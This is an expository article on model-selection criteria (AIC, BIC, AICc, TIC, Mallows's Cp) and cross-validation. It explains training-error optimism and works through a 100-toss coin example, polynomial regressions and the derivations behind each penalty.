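# AIC, BIC and minimum description length: estimating how well a model will predict from its training data alone

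## Why training error is too low, and what has to be estimated

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the minimum description length principle (MDL) are methods for choosing among statistical models using only their training data. Hirotugu Akaike, Gideon Schwarz and Jorma Rissanen introduced them in the 1970s. Analysts typically use them to decide how many terms to keep in a regression, how many past values to use in a forecast, or how many groups a population contains. A fitted model usually describes its training data better than it will predict new data, and extra parameters widen the gap. AIC and BIC therefore add a penalty for each parameter to the training error, while MDL selects the model that allows the shortest encoding of the data.

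### A coin with 60 heads in 100 tosses

In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions indexed by parameters, and a fitted model is one member of that family. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, and we compare two models of it. The first contains only the fair coin, so it has no parameters to fit (k = 0, where k is the number of freely fitted parameters). The second allows any fixed probability p of heads, which has to be estimated from the tosses, so k = 1.

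The likelihood of a fitted model is the probability it gives to the observed data. For 60 heads and 40 tails from a coin with chance p of heads, this is p⁶⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the p that makes this largest, which is 0.6. Such probabilities are tiny, so it is easier to work with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The log loss of a series of tosses is the sum of the log losses of the individual tosses. It is measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. The fair coin has a log loss of 1 bit per toss, or 100 bits in total. The coin fitted at 0.6 has a log loss of 0.737 bits for each head and 1.322 bits for each tail, or 97.1 bits in total.

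Statisticians usually put AIC and BIC on a different scale, minus twice the natural log-likelihood, where lower is better. On that scale the fair coin scores 138.6 and the fitted coin 134.6. MDL measures code lengths in bits, and one bit is 2 ln 2 = 1.386 units on the other scale, so the fitted coin leads by 2.9 bits, or 4.0 units. Published values aren't always directly comparable because definitions differ. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 25* gives AIC the opposite sign, so that higher is better, and the lecture notes *Estimating Error and Selecting Models* divide everything in the definition by n, the number of observations.

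The fitted coin could not have had a higher training loss than the fair coin, because the fair coin belongs to the family of all coins and fitting chooses the member with the lowest loss on those tosses. The two tie only when there are exactly 50 heads, which happens in about 8% of runs of 100 tosses of a fair coin. In the other 92%, the fitted coin has a lower training loss even though the fair coin is exactly right. A model with a separate chance of heads for every toss would have 100 parameters and a training loss of zero, but it would be useless for predicting toss 101.

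So the 2.9 bits are worth something only if the saving recurs on new tosses. The quantity at stake is the out-of-sample error, the expected loss of a fitted model on new data from the source that produced the training data. It depends on the coin's real chance of heads, which nobody knows:

| Real chance of heads | Expected bits for 100 new tosses: real chance known | Fair coin | Coin fitted at 0.6 |
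|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 102.9 |
| 0.55 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.60 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| 0.65 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 |

The fitted coin predicts better than the fair one only if the real chance of heads is above about 0.55. If the real chance is 0.5, the fitted coin loses 2.9 bits instead of saving 2.9 bits.

No prediction can have a lower expected log loss than the true distribution. The extra loss per observation from predicting with another distribution is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, obtain as the excess loss when the loss is logarithmic. For example, giving heads a probability of 0.6 when the coin is fair adds an average of 0.029 bits of loss per toss. Computing the divergence requires knowing the true distribution, but ranking models does not, because the unavoidable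 part of the loss is the same for every candidate. The model with the lowest out-of-sample log loss is therefore also the one with the smallest divergence from the true distribution.

### Optimism, and two ways to deal with it

Training error is too low because the same noise affects both the model's fit and its score. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, called the gap between out-of-sample and training error the optimism. In a single sample the gap can have either sign. For the coin fitted at 0.6, it is 5.8 bits if the coin is really fair, but if the real chance of heads is 0.65, the training error of 97.1 bits is higher than the 94.2 bits expected on new tosses. Efron therefore estimated the average gap over repeated samples, and optimism now usually means this average. Over many runs of 100 tosses of a fair coin, it is just under 1.5 bits. The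 average depends on how much each observation shifts its own prediction towards itself, which explains why it grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the amount of data.

Efron fitted a two-parameter logistic regression to a professional football player's record of 100 field-goal kicks, predicting success from distance. The model got 31 of the kicks wrong, and Efron estimated the gap between this training error and the true error rate at only 1.2 percentage points. Fitted to a random 20 of the kicks, the same model got 8 wrong, and the estimated gap rose to 6.6 points. In a simulation with 20 observations per trial, the true error rate averaged 34.2% and the training error 25.4%. The true rate was higher than the training error in 80% of trials, and higher than Efron's corrected estimate in 54%, close to the ideal of 50%. The correction works on average, but in individual trials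 the estimated gap tended to be large when the actual gap was small, with a correlation of −0.84.

One of the two remedies is to calculate the optimism and add it to the training error. AIC is the best-known example. This takes very little computation and allows every observation to be used in fitting the model, but Arlot and Celisse point out that such corrections rely on assumptions about how the data arose. The other remedy is to measure the error on held-out data.

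In a held-out test, the analyst divides the data at random, fits the model on one part and scores it on the other. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) traces the idea to Larson, who objected in 1931 that people use a regression equation on data other than those that produced it. Because the second part had no influence on the fit, its average loss is an unbiased estimate of the fitted model's out-of-sample error. But that model has seen fewer data than the final one will, so the estimate tends to be too high for the final model. It also depends on how the data happen to be split. In the example of the 100 tosses, if each half contains 30 heads, a coin fitted on the first half beats the fair coin on the second by 1.5 bits. If the first half contains 32 heads and the second 28, the fitted coin loses by 0.5 bits. It loses in a little over a quarter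 of all random halvings.

Cross-validation repeats the held-out test so that every observation is in the test set once. The analyst divides the data into K folds, often five or ten. For each fold, the analyst fits the model on the other folds and scores it on the one left out, then averages the K scores. When K = n, the method is called leave-one-out, and it predicts each observation from all the others. For the coin, it predicts each head with probability 59/99 and each tail with probability 39/99, for a total of 98.6 bits. This is still 1.4 bits less than the fair coin's total, but about half of the apparent saving is gone. Cross-validation requires only a fitting procedure and a loss function, so it also applies to predictors that have no likelihood, such as random forests, but the analyst must fit each model K times.

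### Choosing a predictor, finding the true model, stating the error

People use these tools to find the candidate that will predict best, to identify the true candidate, meaning the smallest model that contains the process behind the data, or to estimate how large the error will be. A method can do well at one of these and badly at another.

The true model need not be the best predictor. Suppose the coin's real chance of heads is 0.51. The fair-coin model is then false, and the model of unknown bias is true. Yet calling the coin fair costs only 0.03 bits per 100 new tosses, while estimating the bias from 100 tosses costs about 0.7 bits on average, because the estimate will be somewhat off. Arlot and Celisse give the general trade-off, which holds approximately in several classical settings:

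expected excess error ≈ error of the model's best member + λk

Here λ is 1/(2n) for log loss in nats, and σ²/n for squared error in a regression whose noise has constant variance σ². Adding a parameter improves prediction if it lowers the first term by more than λ. λ shrinks as n grows, so weaker effects become worth including.

A simulation by Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, shows both parts of this at work. They generated time series of 100, 500, 2,000 and 3,000 values and fitted autoregressions, models that predict each value as a weighted sum of the k values before it, for every k from 1 to 15. The loss was squared error. Training error fell with every added term, since a longer autoregression can imitate a shorter one. Out-of-sample error behaved differently, and it depended on the source:

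- When the source was an autoregression of order 3, out-of-sample error was lowest at order 3 for every length of series. The best predictor and the true model were the same.
- When each value was a fresh noise term minus 0.8 times the previous one, no autoregression of finite order was true, and the best order rose with the length of the series.
- When the source was an autoregression of order 10, order 10 predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 values. With 100 or 500 it did not, even though it was the true model and among the candidates, because ten coefficients were too many to estimate from so few data.

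An analyst with 500 observations cannot easily tell the last two situations apart, and in both, "which order is right?" and "which order should I forecast with?" have different answers. How much this matters depends on the model's use. Ding and colleagues remark that a model chosen for prediction may have been chosen by luck from several close competitors and still predict nearly as well as any of them. Someone who treats the same model as a scientific explanation may be badly misled.

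Cross-validation can be far more informative about the difference between two models' errors than about either error alone. In *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, Wager (2019) compared boosting and regression forests, two ways of combining many decision trees, on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,600 observations. The forests were noticeably more accurate. Yet across the data sets, the cross-validation errors of the two methods had nearly indistinguishable distributions, because most of the variation came from noise in the outcomes that no method could predict. Within any one data set, both methods faced the same noise, which cancelled when one error was subtracted from the other, so cross-validation consistently picked the forest.

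A method can estimate error more accurately and still choose the wrong model more often. Ding and colleagues compared a linear regression on two relevant variables with one that added a third, irrelevant variable. With 20 observations for fitting and 80 for testing, repeated random splits favoured the correct regression in 98.3% of runs. With 220 for fitting and 280 for testing, both regressions were more accurate and so were the estimates of their errors, but the success rate fell to 92.5%. With more data for fitting, the estimated coefficient of the irrelevant variable was closer to zero, so the two regressions were harder to distinguish.

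Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for linear regression by least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other samples from the same source, rather than the error of the model the analyst is about to use. The same holds for a single split and for Mallows's Cp, a close relative of AIC. The usual margins of error for cross-validation are also too narrow, because the folds share training data, which makes their errors correlated. In a simulated classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 variables, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

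Choosing the candidate with the lowest score adds a further bias, because that candidate has often had some luck and its score is then too low. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) includes Reunanen's example of a sonar classifier with a leave-one-out error of 3% and a test error of 25%. A simulation in *Estimating Error and Selecting Models* shows the cause. It has 100 observations and 500 candidate variables, none related to the outcome, so no predictor can achieve an expected squared error below 1. An automatic search picked 25 of the variables using all the data, and leave-one-out cross-validation of the resulting regression then gave an error of 0.217. Each observation was left out when its own outcome was predicted, but it had already helped to select the variables. To get a usable estimate, the analyst has to repeat the entire search within every fold or hold back data that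 the search never uses.

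## AIC: correcting training error by counting parameters

Akaike presented his criterion at a symposium in 1971, and the proceedings appeared in 1973. For a model with k parameters fitted by maximum likelihood, it is

AIC = −2 × (maximised log-likelihood) + 2k

The training log loss in nats is minus the maximised log-likelihood, so AIC is twice the training log loss plus 2 for every parameter. Halving AIC gives the training log loss plus a correction of one nat (1.44 bits) per parameter. Akaike showed that this correction roughly equals the average optimism, summed over all n observations. Half of the optimism arises because the fitted parameters have a lower log loss on the training data than the parameters that predict new data best, by k/2 nats on average. The other half arises because the fitted parameters do worse than those best parameters on n new observations, again by k/2 nats on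 average.

### Where the two halves come from

Write θ for the parameters, θ̂ for their maximum-likelihood estimate and θ* for the values that would predict new data best. If the model contains the true distribution, θ* is the true value. Otherwise it is the member of the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Let L(θ) be the total log loss on the n training observations, and M(θ) the expected total on n new ones. Optimism is the average of M(θ̂) − L(θ̂), which Doucet (2008) splits into three parts by adding and subtracting the losses at θ*:

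M(θ̂) − L(θ̂) = [M(θ̂) − M(θ*)] + [M(θ*) − L(θ*)] + [L(θ*) − L(θ̂)]

The middle bracket averages zero because θ* does not depend on the training data, so at θ* the training data are no easier to predict than new data. The first bracket measures how much worse the fitted parameters predict new data than θ* does, and the last measures how much better they predict the training data.

A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point from its value, slope and curvature there. With a single parameter, the expansions are

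L(θ*) ≈ L(θ̂) + L′(θ̂)(θ* − θ̂) + ½L″(θ̂)(θ* − θ̂)²

M(θ̂) ≈ M(θ*) + M′(θ*)(θ̂ − θ*) + ½M″(θ*)(θ̂ − θ*)²

The slope of L is zero at θ̂ and the slope of M is zero at θ*, because θ̂ minimises L and θ* minimises M. Both curvatures are close to nV, where V is the expected second derivative of the log loss of one observation. The advantage on the training data and the shortfall on new data are therefore both about ½nV(θ̂ − θ*)². Graphically, L and M are roughly parabolas of the same shape with different lowest points, so each curve rises by about the same amount between its own lowest point and the other's.

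It remains to find the average size of (θ̂ − θ*)². If the model is true and n is large, the variance of a maximum-likelihood estimate is 1/(nV), so nV(θ̂ − θ*)² averages 1 and each half averages ½ nat. With k parameters, V becomes a k × k matrix (the Fisher information), and the quantity to average is

Q = n(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ*)

For large n, Q behaves like the sum of k squared standard normal variables, which has a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom and a mean of k. Each half is ½Q, so together they average k nats. The University of Michigan's *AIC and BIC derivations* (2024) obtains the new-data half this way, and Zhang, Yang and Ding's *Information criteria for model selection* obtains both.

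The gap in one sample can be far from the average gap, as the coin example shows. The standard error of the proportion of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so 60 heads is two standard errors above 50, and Q is about 4. If the coin is fair, the gap of 5.8 bits between the fitted coin's training loss and its expected loss on new tosses is therefore about four times the average.

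### When an extra parameter improves prediction

The fair coin has no parameters, so its AIC is the uncorrected 138.6. The fitted coin's AIC is 134.6 + 2 = 136.6, which is lower, so AIC selects it. In bits, the corrected score is 98.5 for the fitted coin and 100 for the fair one. Leave-one-out cross-validation gave the fitted coin almost the same score, 98.6 bits.

The derivation also gives the point at which estimating the bias begins to help. On average, the estimate costs half a nat over the next 100 tosses. Calling the coin fair costs about 2nδ² nats, where δ is the distance of the real chance of heads from one half. With n = 100, these costs are equal at δ = 0.05, which is one standard error. If the real chance lies between 0.45 and 0.55, an analyst with 100 tosses will on average predict better by ignoring them and calling the coin fair. With 10,000 tosses the standard error is 0.005,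 and the range shrinks to 0.495–0.505. (The coin fitted at 0.6 also broke even at a real chance of 0.55, but only because 60 heads happens to lie two standard errors from 50.)

But an analyst sees only the proportion of heads, not the real chance, and AIC's threshold for the proportion is wider. An extra parameter lowers AIC only if it cuts the training log loss by more than 1 nat, which in 100 tosses takes at least 58 heads or at most 42. The threshold is wider because chance variation tends to push the proportion away from one half. The proportion's squared distance from one half averages δ² plus the squared standard error, so when δ is one standard error, that average is two squared standard errors. AIC's threshold is the square root of this, or 1.41 standard errors. A fair coin still crosses it in about 13% of series of 100 tosses, a mild case of AIC's tendency to keep useless parameters.

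### What the derivation assumes

Each step of the argument depends on a condition. The expansions need a smooth likelihood. The slope of L is zero at θ̂ only if the analyst fitted by maximum likelihood and the best value lies away from the edges of the permitted range. There must be a single best value for θ̂ to approach, which rules out some models with interchangeable parts, such as mixtures of several populations, for which the parameter count k means little. The sample size n must be large enough to bring θ̂ close to θ*, so that the higher terms of the expansion are negligible. Replacing the variance of the estimate by 1/(nV) requires a model close to the truth.

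*A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out a difficulty that textbook derivations usually skip. The neglected terms become small with high probability, but their average can still be large if a few rare samples make them enormous. For example, the probability that 100 tosses of a fair coin all land the same way is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. If they do, maximum likelihood gives the other side a probability of zero, and the expected log loss on new tosses is infinite. An average that includes this case is also infinite, so the optimism that AIC approximates does not strictly exist for the unrestricted coin. Restricting the chance of heads to between 0.001 and 0.999 makes the average finite and changes nothing in practice. Li and colleagues prove the general result under conditions that limit such extremes, including a bound on the average fourth power of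 √n times the estimation error.

They also show that the observations need not be independent, provided the dependence fades as they get further apart and the model describes it, as an autoregression can. Ignoring dependence is more serious because it can make AIC's penalty too small. Suppose the coin landed heads 30 times in only 50 tosses, and a clerk entered every toss twice. The file still has 60 heads in 100 rows, and the AIC values are still 138.6 and 136.6. But the proportion of heads now has twice the variance that the model implies, so Q averages 2 instead of 1. The right penalty for the fitted coin is therefore 4, which raises its score to 138.6, the same as the fair coin's.

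### Takeuchi's penalty for a wrong model

Kei Takeuchi worked out in 1976 what should replace k when the model is wrong. Let J be the variance of the slope of one observation's log loss at θ*. (For dependent data, Li and colleagues use the variance of the summed slopes, divided by n.) For large n, the variance of θ̂ is V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, and the average of Q is the trace of JV⁻¹, the sum of that matrix's diagonal elements. The criterion, known as TIC, is therefore

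TIC = −2 × (maximised log-likelihood) + 2 tr(JV⁻¹)

When the model is true, J equals V, the trace is k and TIC reduces to AIC.

For a normal distribution with fitted mean and variance, the trace is 1 + (κ − 1)/2, where κ is the kurtosis of the data (the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance). Normal data have κ = 3, so the trace is 2, the number of parameters. Double-exponential data have heavier tails, with κ = 6 and a trace of 3.5. Uniform data have κ = 1.8 and a trace of 1.4. Counting parameters can therefore correct too little or too much when the model is wrong.

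Analysts seldom use TIC. Ding and colleagues attribute this to its computational complexity. Ward (2023), in *Improving the Performance and Stability of TIC and ICE*, attributes it to the numerical behaviour of the trace term, among other reasons. Even in the simple normal example, the estimated trace depends on fourth powers, so a few extreme observations can dominate it. The usual estimate of J also averages over single observations, so it misses dependence between them and gives a trace of exactly 1 for the double-entered coin.

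A better penalty doesn't always lead to a better choice of model, either. Yanagihara and Kamo compared several bias-corrected versions of AIC for choosing variables in small and moderate samples. Corrections that allowed for a wrong formula for the mean helped more than corrections that allowed for a wrong error distribution. In large samples the corrections made no difference, because all the versions end up choosing the same model. AIC often still chooses well when a model is wrong, because an error in the penalty stays about the same size as n grows, while the excess log loss of a badly wrong model grows in proportion to n. The trace matters most when the candidates are nearly tied.

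### Optimism as a covariance, and Mallows's Cp

Efron derived optimism in a way that does not start from a parameter count. Take squared error, and let yᵢ be an observed outcome and ŷᵢ its fitted value. Now imagine a new set of outcomes, generated at the same values of the predictors. A new outcome is independent of ŷᵢ, but the old one helped to determine it. When both squared errors are written out, everything cancels on average except the covariance:

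total optimism = 2 Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

This formula holds for any fitting method and any n, even if the model is false. For log loss on yes-or-no outcomes, replacing ŷᵢ with the fitted log odds gives the optimism on AIC's scale. For the coin, changing one toss from tails to heads raises the fitted chance by 0.01 and the fitted log odds by about 0.04. Multiplying the change in log odds by the variance of one toss, 0.25, gives a covariance of 0.01 per toss, or 1 over the 100 tosses. Doubling that total gives AIC's penalty of 2.

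In a linear regression fitted by least squares, with d coefficients and independent errors of variance σ², the covariances add up to dσ². The corrected training error is therefore RSS + 2dσ², where RSS is the residual sum of squares. Colin Mallows's Cp statistic, from 1973, is this quantity up to rescaling. Analysts have to supply σ², usually by estimating it from the largest candidate model. Efron notes that Cp is then unbiased even for a smaller model that omits relevant variables, as long as the largest model contains the true one. If analysts use the smaller model's residual variance instead, Cp tends to overstate that model's error, because the omitted effects inflate the variance. With large samples, Cp and AIC usually select the same model.

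Dividing the summed covariance by σ² gives an effective number of parameters, which extends the correction to methods that shrink their estimates. If an analyst fits a regression with ten coefficients and then halves all the fitted values, each outcome has half its former influence on its own prediction, so the effective number is five. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients by adding λ times the sum of their squares to the squared error. If the d predictors are uncorrelated and on a suitable common scale, it multiplies each coefficient by 1/(1 + λ), so the effective number is d/(1 + λ), whereas a plain count would be d however strong the penalty.

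When no formula is available, a computer can estimate the covariance by simulating new outcomes from a fitted model and refitting to each set. Efron tried this on the field-goal kicks. For the full 100 kicks, the result agreed with his formula. For the subset of 20, the simulation gave 5.9 percentage points and the formula gave 6.6. He used thousands of simulated data sets for the comparison but found 200 gave reasonable estimates.

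The covariance formula measures error for new outcomes at the old predictor values. The error is larger at new predictor values, and the difference grows with the number of coefficients. In a correctly specified regression with 20 observations and six coefficients, the expected error per observation is 0.70σ² on the training data and 1.30σ² for new outcomes at the old predictor values. For new predictor values drawn from a normal distribution, it is 1.46σ², according to a formula in *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (Leeb, 2008).

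The error an analyst needs to estimate depends on the application. A laboratory that will repeat an experiment at the same doses needs the error at the old values, while a lender scoring new applicants needs the error at new ones. Efron compared Cp and leave-one-out cross-validation as estimates of both errors in 20 simulated regressions of 20 observations each. For the error at the old values, Cp had a mean squared error of 0.35 and cross-validation 1.60. For the error at new values, Cp had 1.71 and cross-validation 1.47. Efron saw these results as some practical reason to prefer Cp when comparing models, though he did not think the evidence overwhelming.

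### Small samples: AICc

AIC's penalty is a large-sample approximation, and it is too small when k is a sizeable fraction of n. For linear regression with normal errors, the average optimism has an exact formula. Besides the coefficients, the analyst fits the error variance, and its maximum-likelihood estimate, RSS/n, is too low on average. Predictions based on it are overconfident, and log loss punishes overconfidence heavily. The exact penalty is 2k × n/(n − k − 1), where k includes the variance. Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai proposed the resulting criterion in 1989, usually written as

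AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

With k = 7 and n = 200, the total penalty is 14.6 instead of 14. With n = 20 it is 23.3.

In an invented example, an analyst fits polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 5 to 20 observations and computes AIC by the usual shortcut for regression, n ln(RSS/n) + 2k. For a straight line, k = 3, counting the intercept, the slope and the error variance. For Cp, σ² is estimated from the degree-5 fit, which has a residual sum of squares (RSS) of 12.6 and 20 − 6 = 14 degrees of freedom, so the estimate is 12.6/14 = 0.9.

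| Degree | k | RSS | AIC | AICc | RSS + 2dσ² (Cp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 24.0 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 27.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.0 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 7 | 12.6 | 4.8 | 14.1 | 23.4 |

AIC selects degree 5, Cp scores degrees 2 and 5 equally, and AICc selects degree 2 by a wide margin. For degree 5 to beat degree 2, the residual sum of squares must fall from 18 to below 13.3 under AIC, or below 9.6 under AICc. If degree 2 were exactly right, the three extra coefficients would still lower it to about 14.8 on average. The actual value for degree 5, 12.6, is only moderately lower than that, so AICc's choice looks safer here.

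The formula for AICc assumes normal errors and a correct linear model, and other kinds of model need other corrections. It also estimates log loss, which may not be the loss the analyst cares about. Leeb studied squared error at new predictor values when d is not small compared with n. Converted to the scale of squared error, AIC comes close to the true error multiplied by

e^(2r)(1 − r)², where r = d/n

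This factor is 0.99 when r is 0.1, but 0.68 when r is 0.5 and 0.06 when r is 0.9. The larger the model, the more AIC understates its error, so large models look better than they are. AICc instead overstates squared error, by about 85% in large samples with r = 0.5. Leeb found that generalised cross-validation, which divides the training error RSS/n by (1 − r)², stays close to the true error throughout this range, provided r is not too near 1 and the number of candidates is not too large. For the three polynomials it gives 1.48, 1.25 and 1.29, so degree 2 has the lowest estimated error by a small margin.

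### Comparing AIC values

You can tell almost nothing about how good a model is from a single AIC value. If the 100 tosses had been 60 heads in a row followed by 40 tails, AIC would still be 138.6 for the fair coin and 136.6 for the fitted one, although no coin with a fixed bias could plausibly have produced that series. Analysts need other checks to detect such problems, such as looking for patterns in the residuals. The value also depends on the units of measurement. Recording heights in millimetres instead of metres adds 276 to the AIC of any normal regression with 20 observations, without changing its predictions.

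Differences in AIC between models fitted to the same data are more informative than a single model's AIC, and more precise. The middle bracket of the derivation averages zero but can be large in a single sample. With 100 normal errors of known variance, its standard deviation is about 7 nats, or 14 units of AIC. Competing models that are close to the truth share nearly all of this noise, so it largely cancels in the difference, as in Wager's simulations. The models don't have to be nested (one a special case of the other).

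The comparison is valid only if both models give probabilities to the same observations on the same scale. The most common way to break this rule is to drop rows. A statistical package may silently omit observations with a missing value for one predictor, which leaves less loss to add up. The fair coin's AIC over 90 tosses is 124.8, which is 13.9 lower than over 100, even though the model is no better. Dropped observations also affect comparisons between autoregressions. If the highest order is 10, that model needs ten earlier values before it can make a prediction, so the analyst should score every order on the values from the eleventh onwards.

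Transforming the outcome causes a similar error. A model of income and a model of the logarithm of income give densities on different scales, so their AIC values can't be compared directly. Adding 2 Σ ln yᵢ to the AIC of the log-income model, where the yᵢ are the untransformed incomes, converts it to the income scale.

Programs also differ in the constants they leave out. The regression shortcut omits n ln(2π) + n, as Zhang and colleagues show, which is 56.8 for 20 observations. If one program scored the polynomial of degree 2 with the constant and another scored the polynomial of degree 5 without it, the AIC values would be 62.7 and 4.8, and almost all of that gap would come from the constant. The coin example also has such a constant. An analyst who records only the number of heads, and not their order, includes in the likelihood the number of ways to arrange 60 heads among 100 tosses.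 That lowers both AIC values by 129.6, to 9.0 and 7.0, without changing the difference between them.

Forgetting to count the error variance as a parameter is often harmless, because it lowers every regression's AIC by 2. It matters if a rival model has no variance to fit, or if the analyst uses AICc. In the polynomial example, the omission would shrink AICc's margin for degree 2 over degree 5 from 5.5 to 3.8. Ding and colleagues write AICc's extra term as 2(d + 1)(d + 2)/(n − d − 2), which equals the term given above if d counts the coefficients but not the variance, so anyone copying a formula should check which count it uses.

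Analysts often convert differences into Akaike weights. If Δᵢ is the amount by which a model's AIC exceeds the lowest among the candidates, the model's weight is

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

The weights add up to 1, and analysts use them to average the predictions of several models or to show how close the models' scores are. For the coin, the weights are 0.73 for the fitted model and 0.27 for the fair one. For the polynomials, AICc gives weights of 0.205, 0.748 and 0.047 to degrees 1, 2 and 5. The weights are unreliable if the penalty is inaccurate. Uncorrected AIC, for example, would have given degree 5 a weight of 0.60.

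Some textbooks interpret a weight as the probability that the model is the best predictor among the candidates, but the coin example is a reason to be careful with this reading. When the coin is fair, the fitted model's AIC exceeds the fair coin's by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so chance alone can easily produce a difference of 2 in either direction. The excess can never be more than 2, because the fitted model's training loss is never higher than the fair coin's. The fair coin's weight therefore cannot rise above 0.73, even if exactly half of a million tosses are heads.

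## BIC: approximating the probability a model gave the data in advance

The formula for the Bayesian information criterion differs from AIC's only in the penalty, which is ln n per parameter instead of 2:

BIC = −2 × (maximised log-likelihood) + k ln n

*Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) derives this penalty by approximating a probability rather than by estimating optimism. This is the probability that a model gave the data before anyone had seen them, when its parameters were still unknown.

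For the 100 tosses, the fair coin has a BIC of 138.6 and the fitted coin has 134.6 + 4.6 = 139.2, so BIC selects the fair coin, whereas AIC selects the fitted one. BIC would select the fitted coin only with at least 61 heads or at most 39. A fair coin gives such a result in 3.5% of series, compared with 13% for AIC's threshold. The penalty grows with n, so BIC wrongly rejects the fair coin less often as data accumulate. BIC is therefore consistent, meaning that its probability of selecting the smallest true model approaches one.

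### The marginal likelihood

A model with an unknown parameter gives a data set no definite probability until someone specifies how plausible the different parameter values are. Bayesian analysts do this with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that they choose before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over the prior. If g(θ) is the prior density, it is

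p(data) = ∫ p(data | θ) g(θ) dθ

If the prior for the coin is uniform, so that every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the average of p⁶⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰ is 60! × 40!/101!, and minus twice its logarithm is 138.8. The fair coin has no unknown chance of heads to average over, so its score is still 138.6. At its best value, 0.6, the model of unknown bias makes the data 7.5 times as probable as the fair coin does. But the average also includes values such as 0.3, at which the data are about 29 million times less probable than under the fair coin.

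The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is called the Bayes factor, and here it is 1.10 in favour of the fair coin. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the odds after the data. An analyst who thought the models equally plausible would now give the fair coin a probability of 0.52, and one who started at 0.90 would end at 0.91. These probabilities assume that one of the candidates is true. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, warns that if all the candidates are poor, a probability close to one means only that a model is better than the others.

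Averaging penalises flexibility because a model that could have produced many data sets has to spread its probability among them. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues give a historical example in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022). Early twentieth-century astronomers had several explanations for irregularities in Mercury's orbit, including an undiscovered planet and a change to Newton's law of gravity. General relativity allowed far fewer orbits than its rivals, and the observed orbit was one of them. Jefferys and Berger calculated that general relativity had a much higher marginal likelihood than its rivals.

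### From the integral to k ln n

The integral seldom has an exact solution. Schwarz used Laplace's method, which Lanterman (2000), in *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*, sets out step by step. As in the derivation of AIC, the training log loss L has zero slope and a curvature of about nV at the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, so with one parameter

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½nV(θ − θ̂)²

The likelihood is e to the power −L(θ). It is therefore approximately a bell curve centred on θ̂ with a standard deviation of 1/√(nV), and the area under it is its height times √(2π/(nV)). If the prior density hardly changes across this narrow region, it can come out of the integral as the constant g(θ̂). The marginal likelihood is then about

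(maximised likelihood) × g(θ̂) × √(2π/(nV))

With k parameters, the region of high likelihood has a width proportional to 1/√n in each of k directions, so its volume shrinks in proportion to n^(−k/2). Taking minus twice the logarithm gives

−2 ln p(data) ≈ −2 × (maximised log-likelihood) + k ln n − k ln 2π + ln det V − 2 ln g(θ̂)

The first two terms are BIC. The penalty grows with n because more data leave a smaller fraction of the prior's parameter values consistent with the observations. The k ln n term comes from averaging over the parameters within each model, whatever prior probabilities the analyst gives to the models themselves. Lanterman corrects the common misreading of it as a prior preference for models with few parameters.

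### What the dropped terms are worth

BIC drops the constant k ln 2π, the Fisher information term ln det V and the prior density at the estimate. These terms do not grow with n, whereas a false model's excess log loss grows in proportion to n and the penalty grows with ln n. So with enough data, the dropped terms stop affecting which model is chosen. Schwarz concluded that the criterion is valid in large samples even for people who do not use priors.

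In 100 tosses the dropped terms are big enough to matter:

| Score (lower is better) | Fair coin | Unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| BIC | 138.6 | 139.2 |
| BIC with the 2π term kept | 138.6 | 137.4 |
| Laplace's method, uniform prior | 138.6 | 138.8 |
| Exact, uniform prior from 0 to 1 | 138.6 | 138.8 |
| Exact, uniform prior from 0.4 to 0.6 | 138.6 | 136.9 |

Laplace's method is accurate to about 0.01 here, so nearly all of BIC's error comes from the dropped terms. David Draper suggested in 1995 that analysts should keep the 2π term. In the coin example, this makes the approximation worse and reverses the choice of model, because the 2π term largely cancels with the Fisher information term, which Draper's version still drops. Lanterman reports that Draper and his critics each found examples that supported their own position.

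BIC implicitly assumes the unit information prior, a normal distribution centred on θ̂ that carries as much information as a single observation. With this prior, the three dropped terms add up to zero. For the coin, its density at 0.6 is 0.81, while the uniform prior's is 1, so BIC penalises the unknown bias slightly more than the exact calculation does. An analyst who uses BIC is in effect accepting this prior for every parameter. It's a reasonable default when little is known, but it can be far from what the analyst believes. If the analyst's own prior has a tenth of the unit information prior's density at the estimate, the score of a one-parameter model rises by 4.6, as much as BIC's entire penalty with 100 observations.

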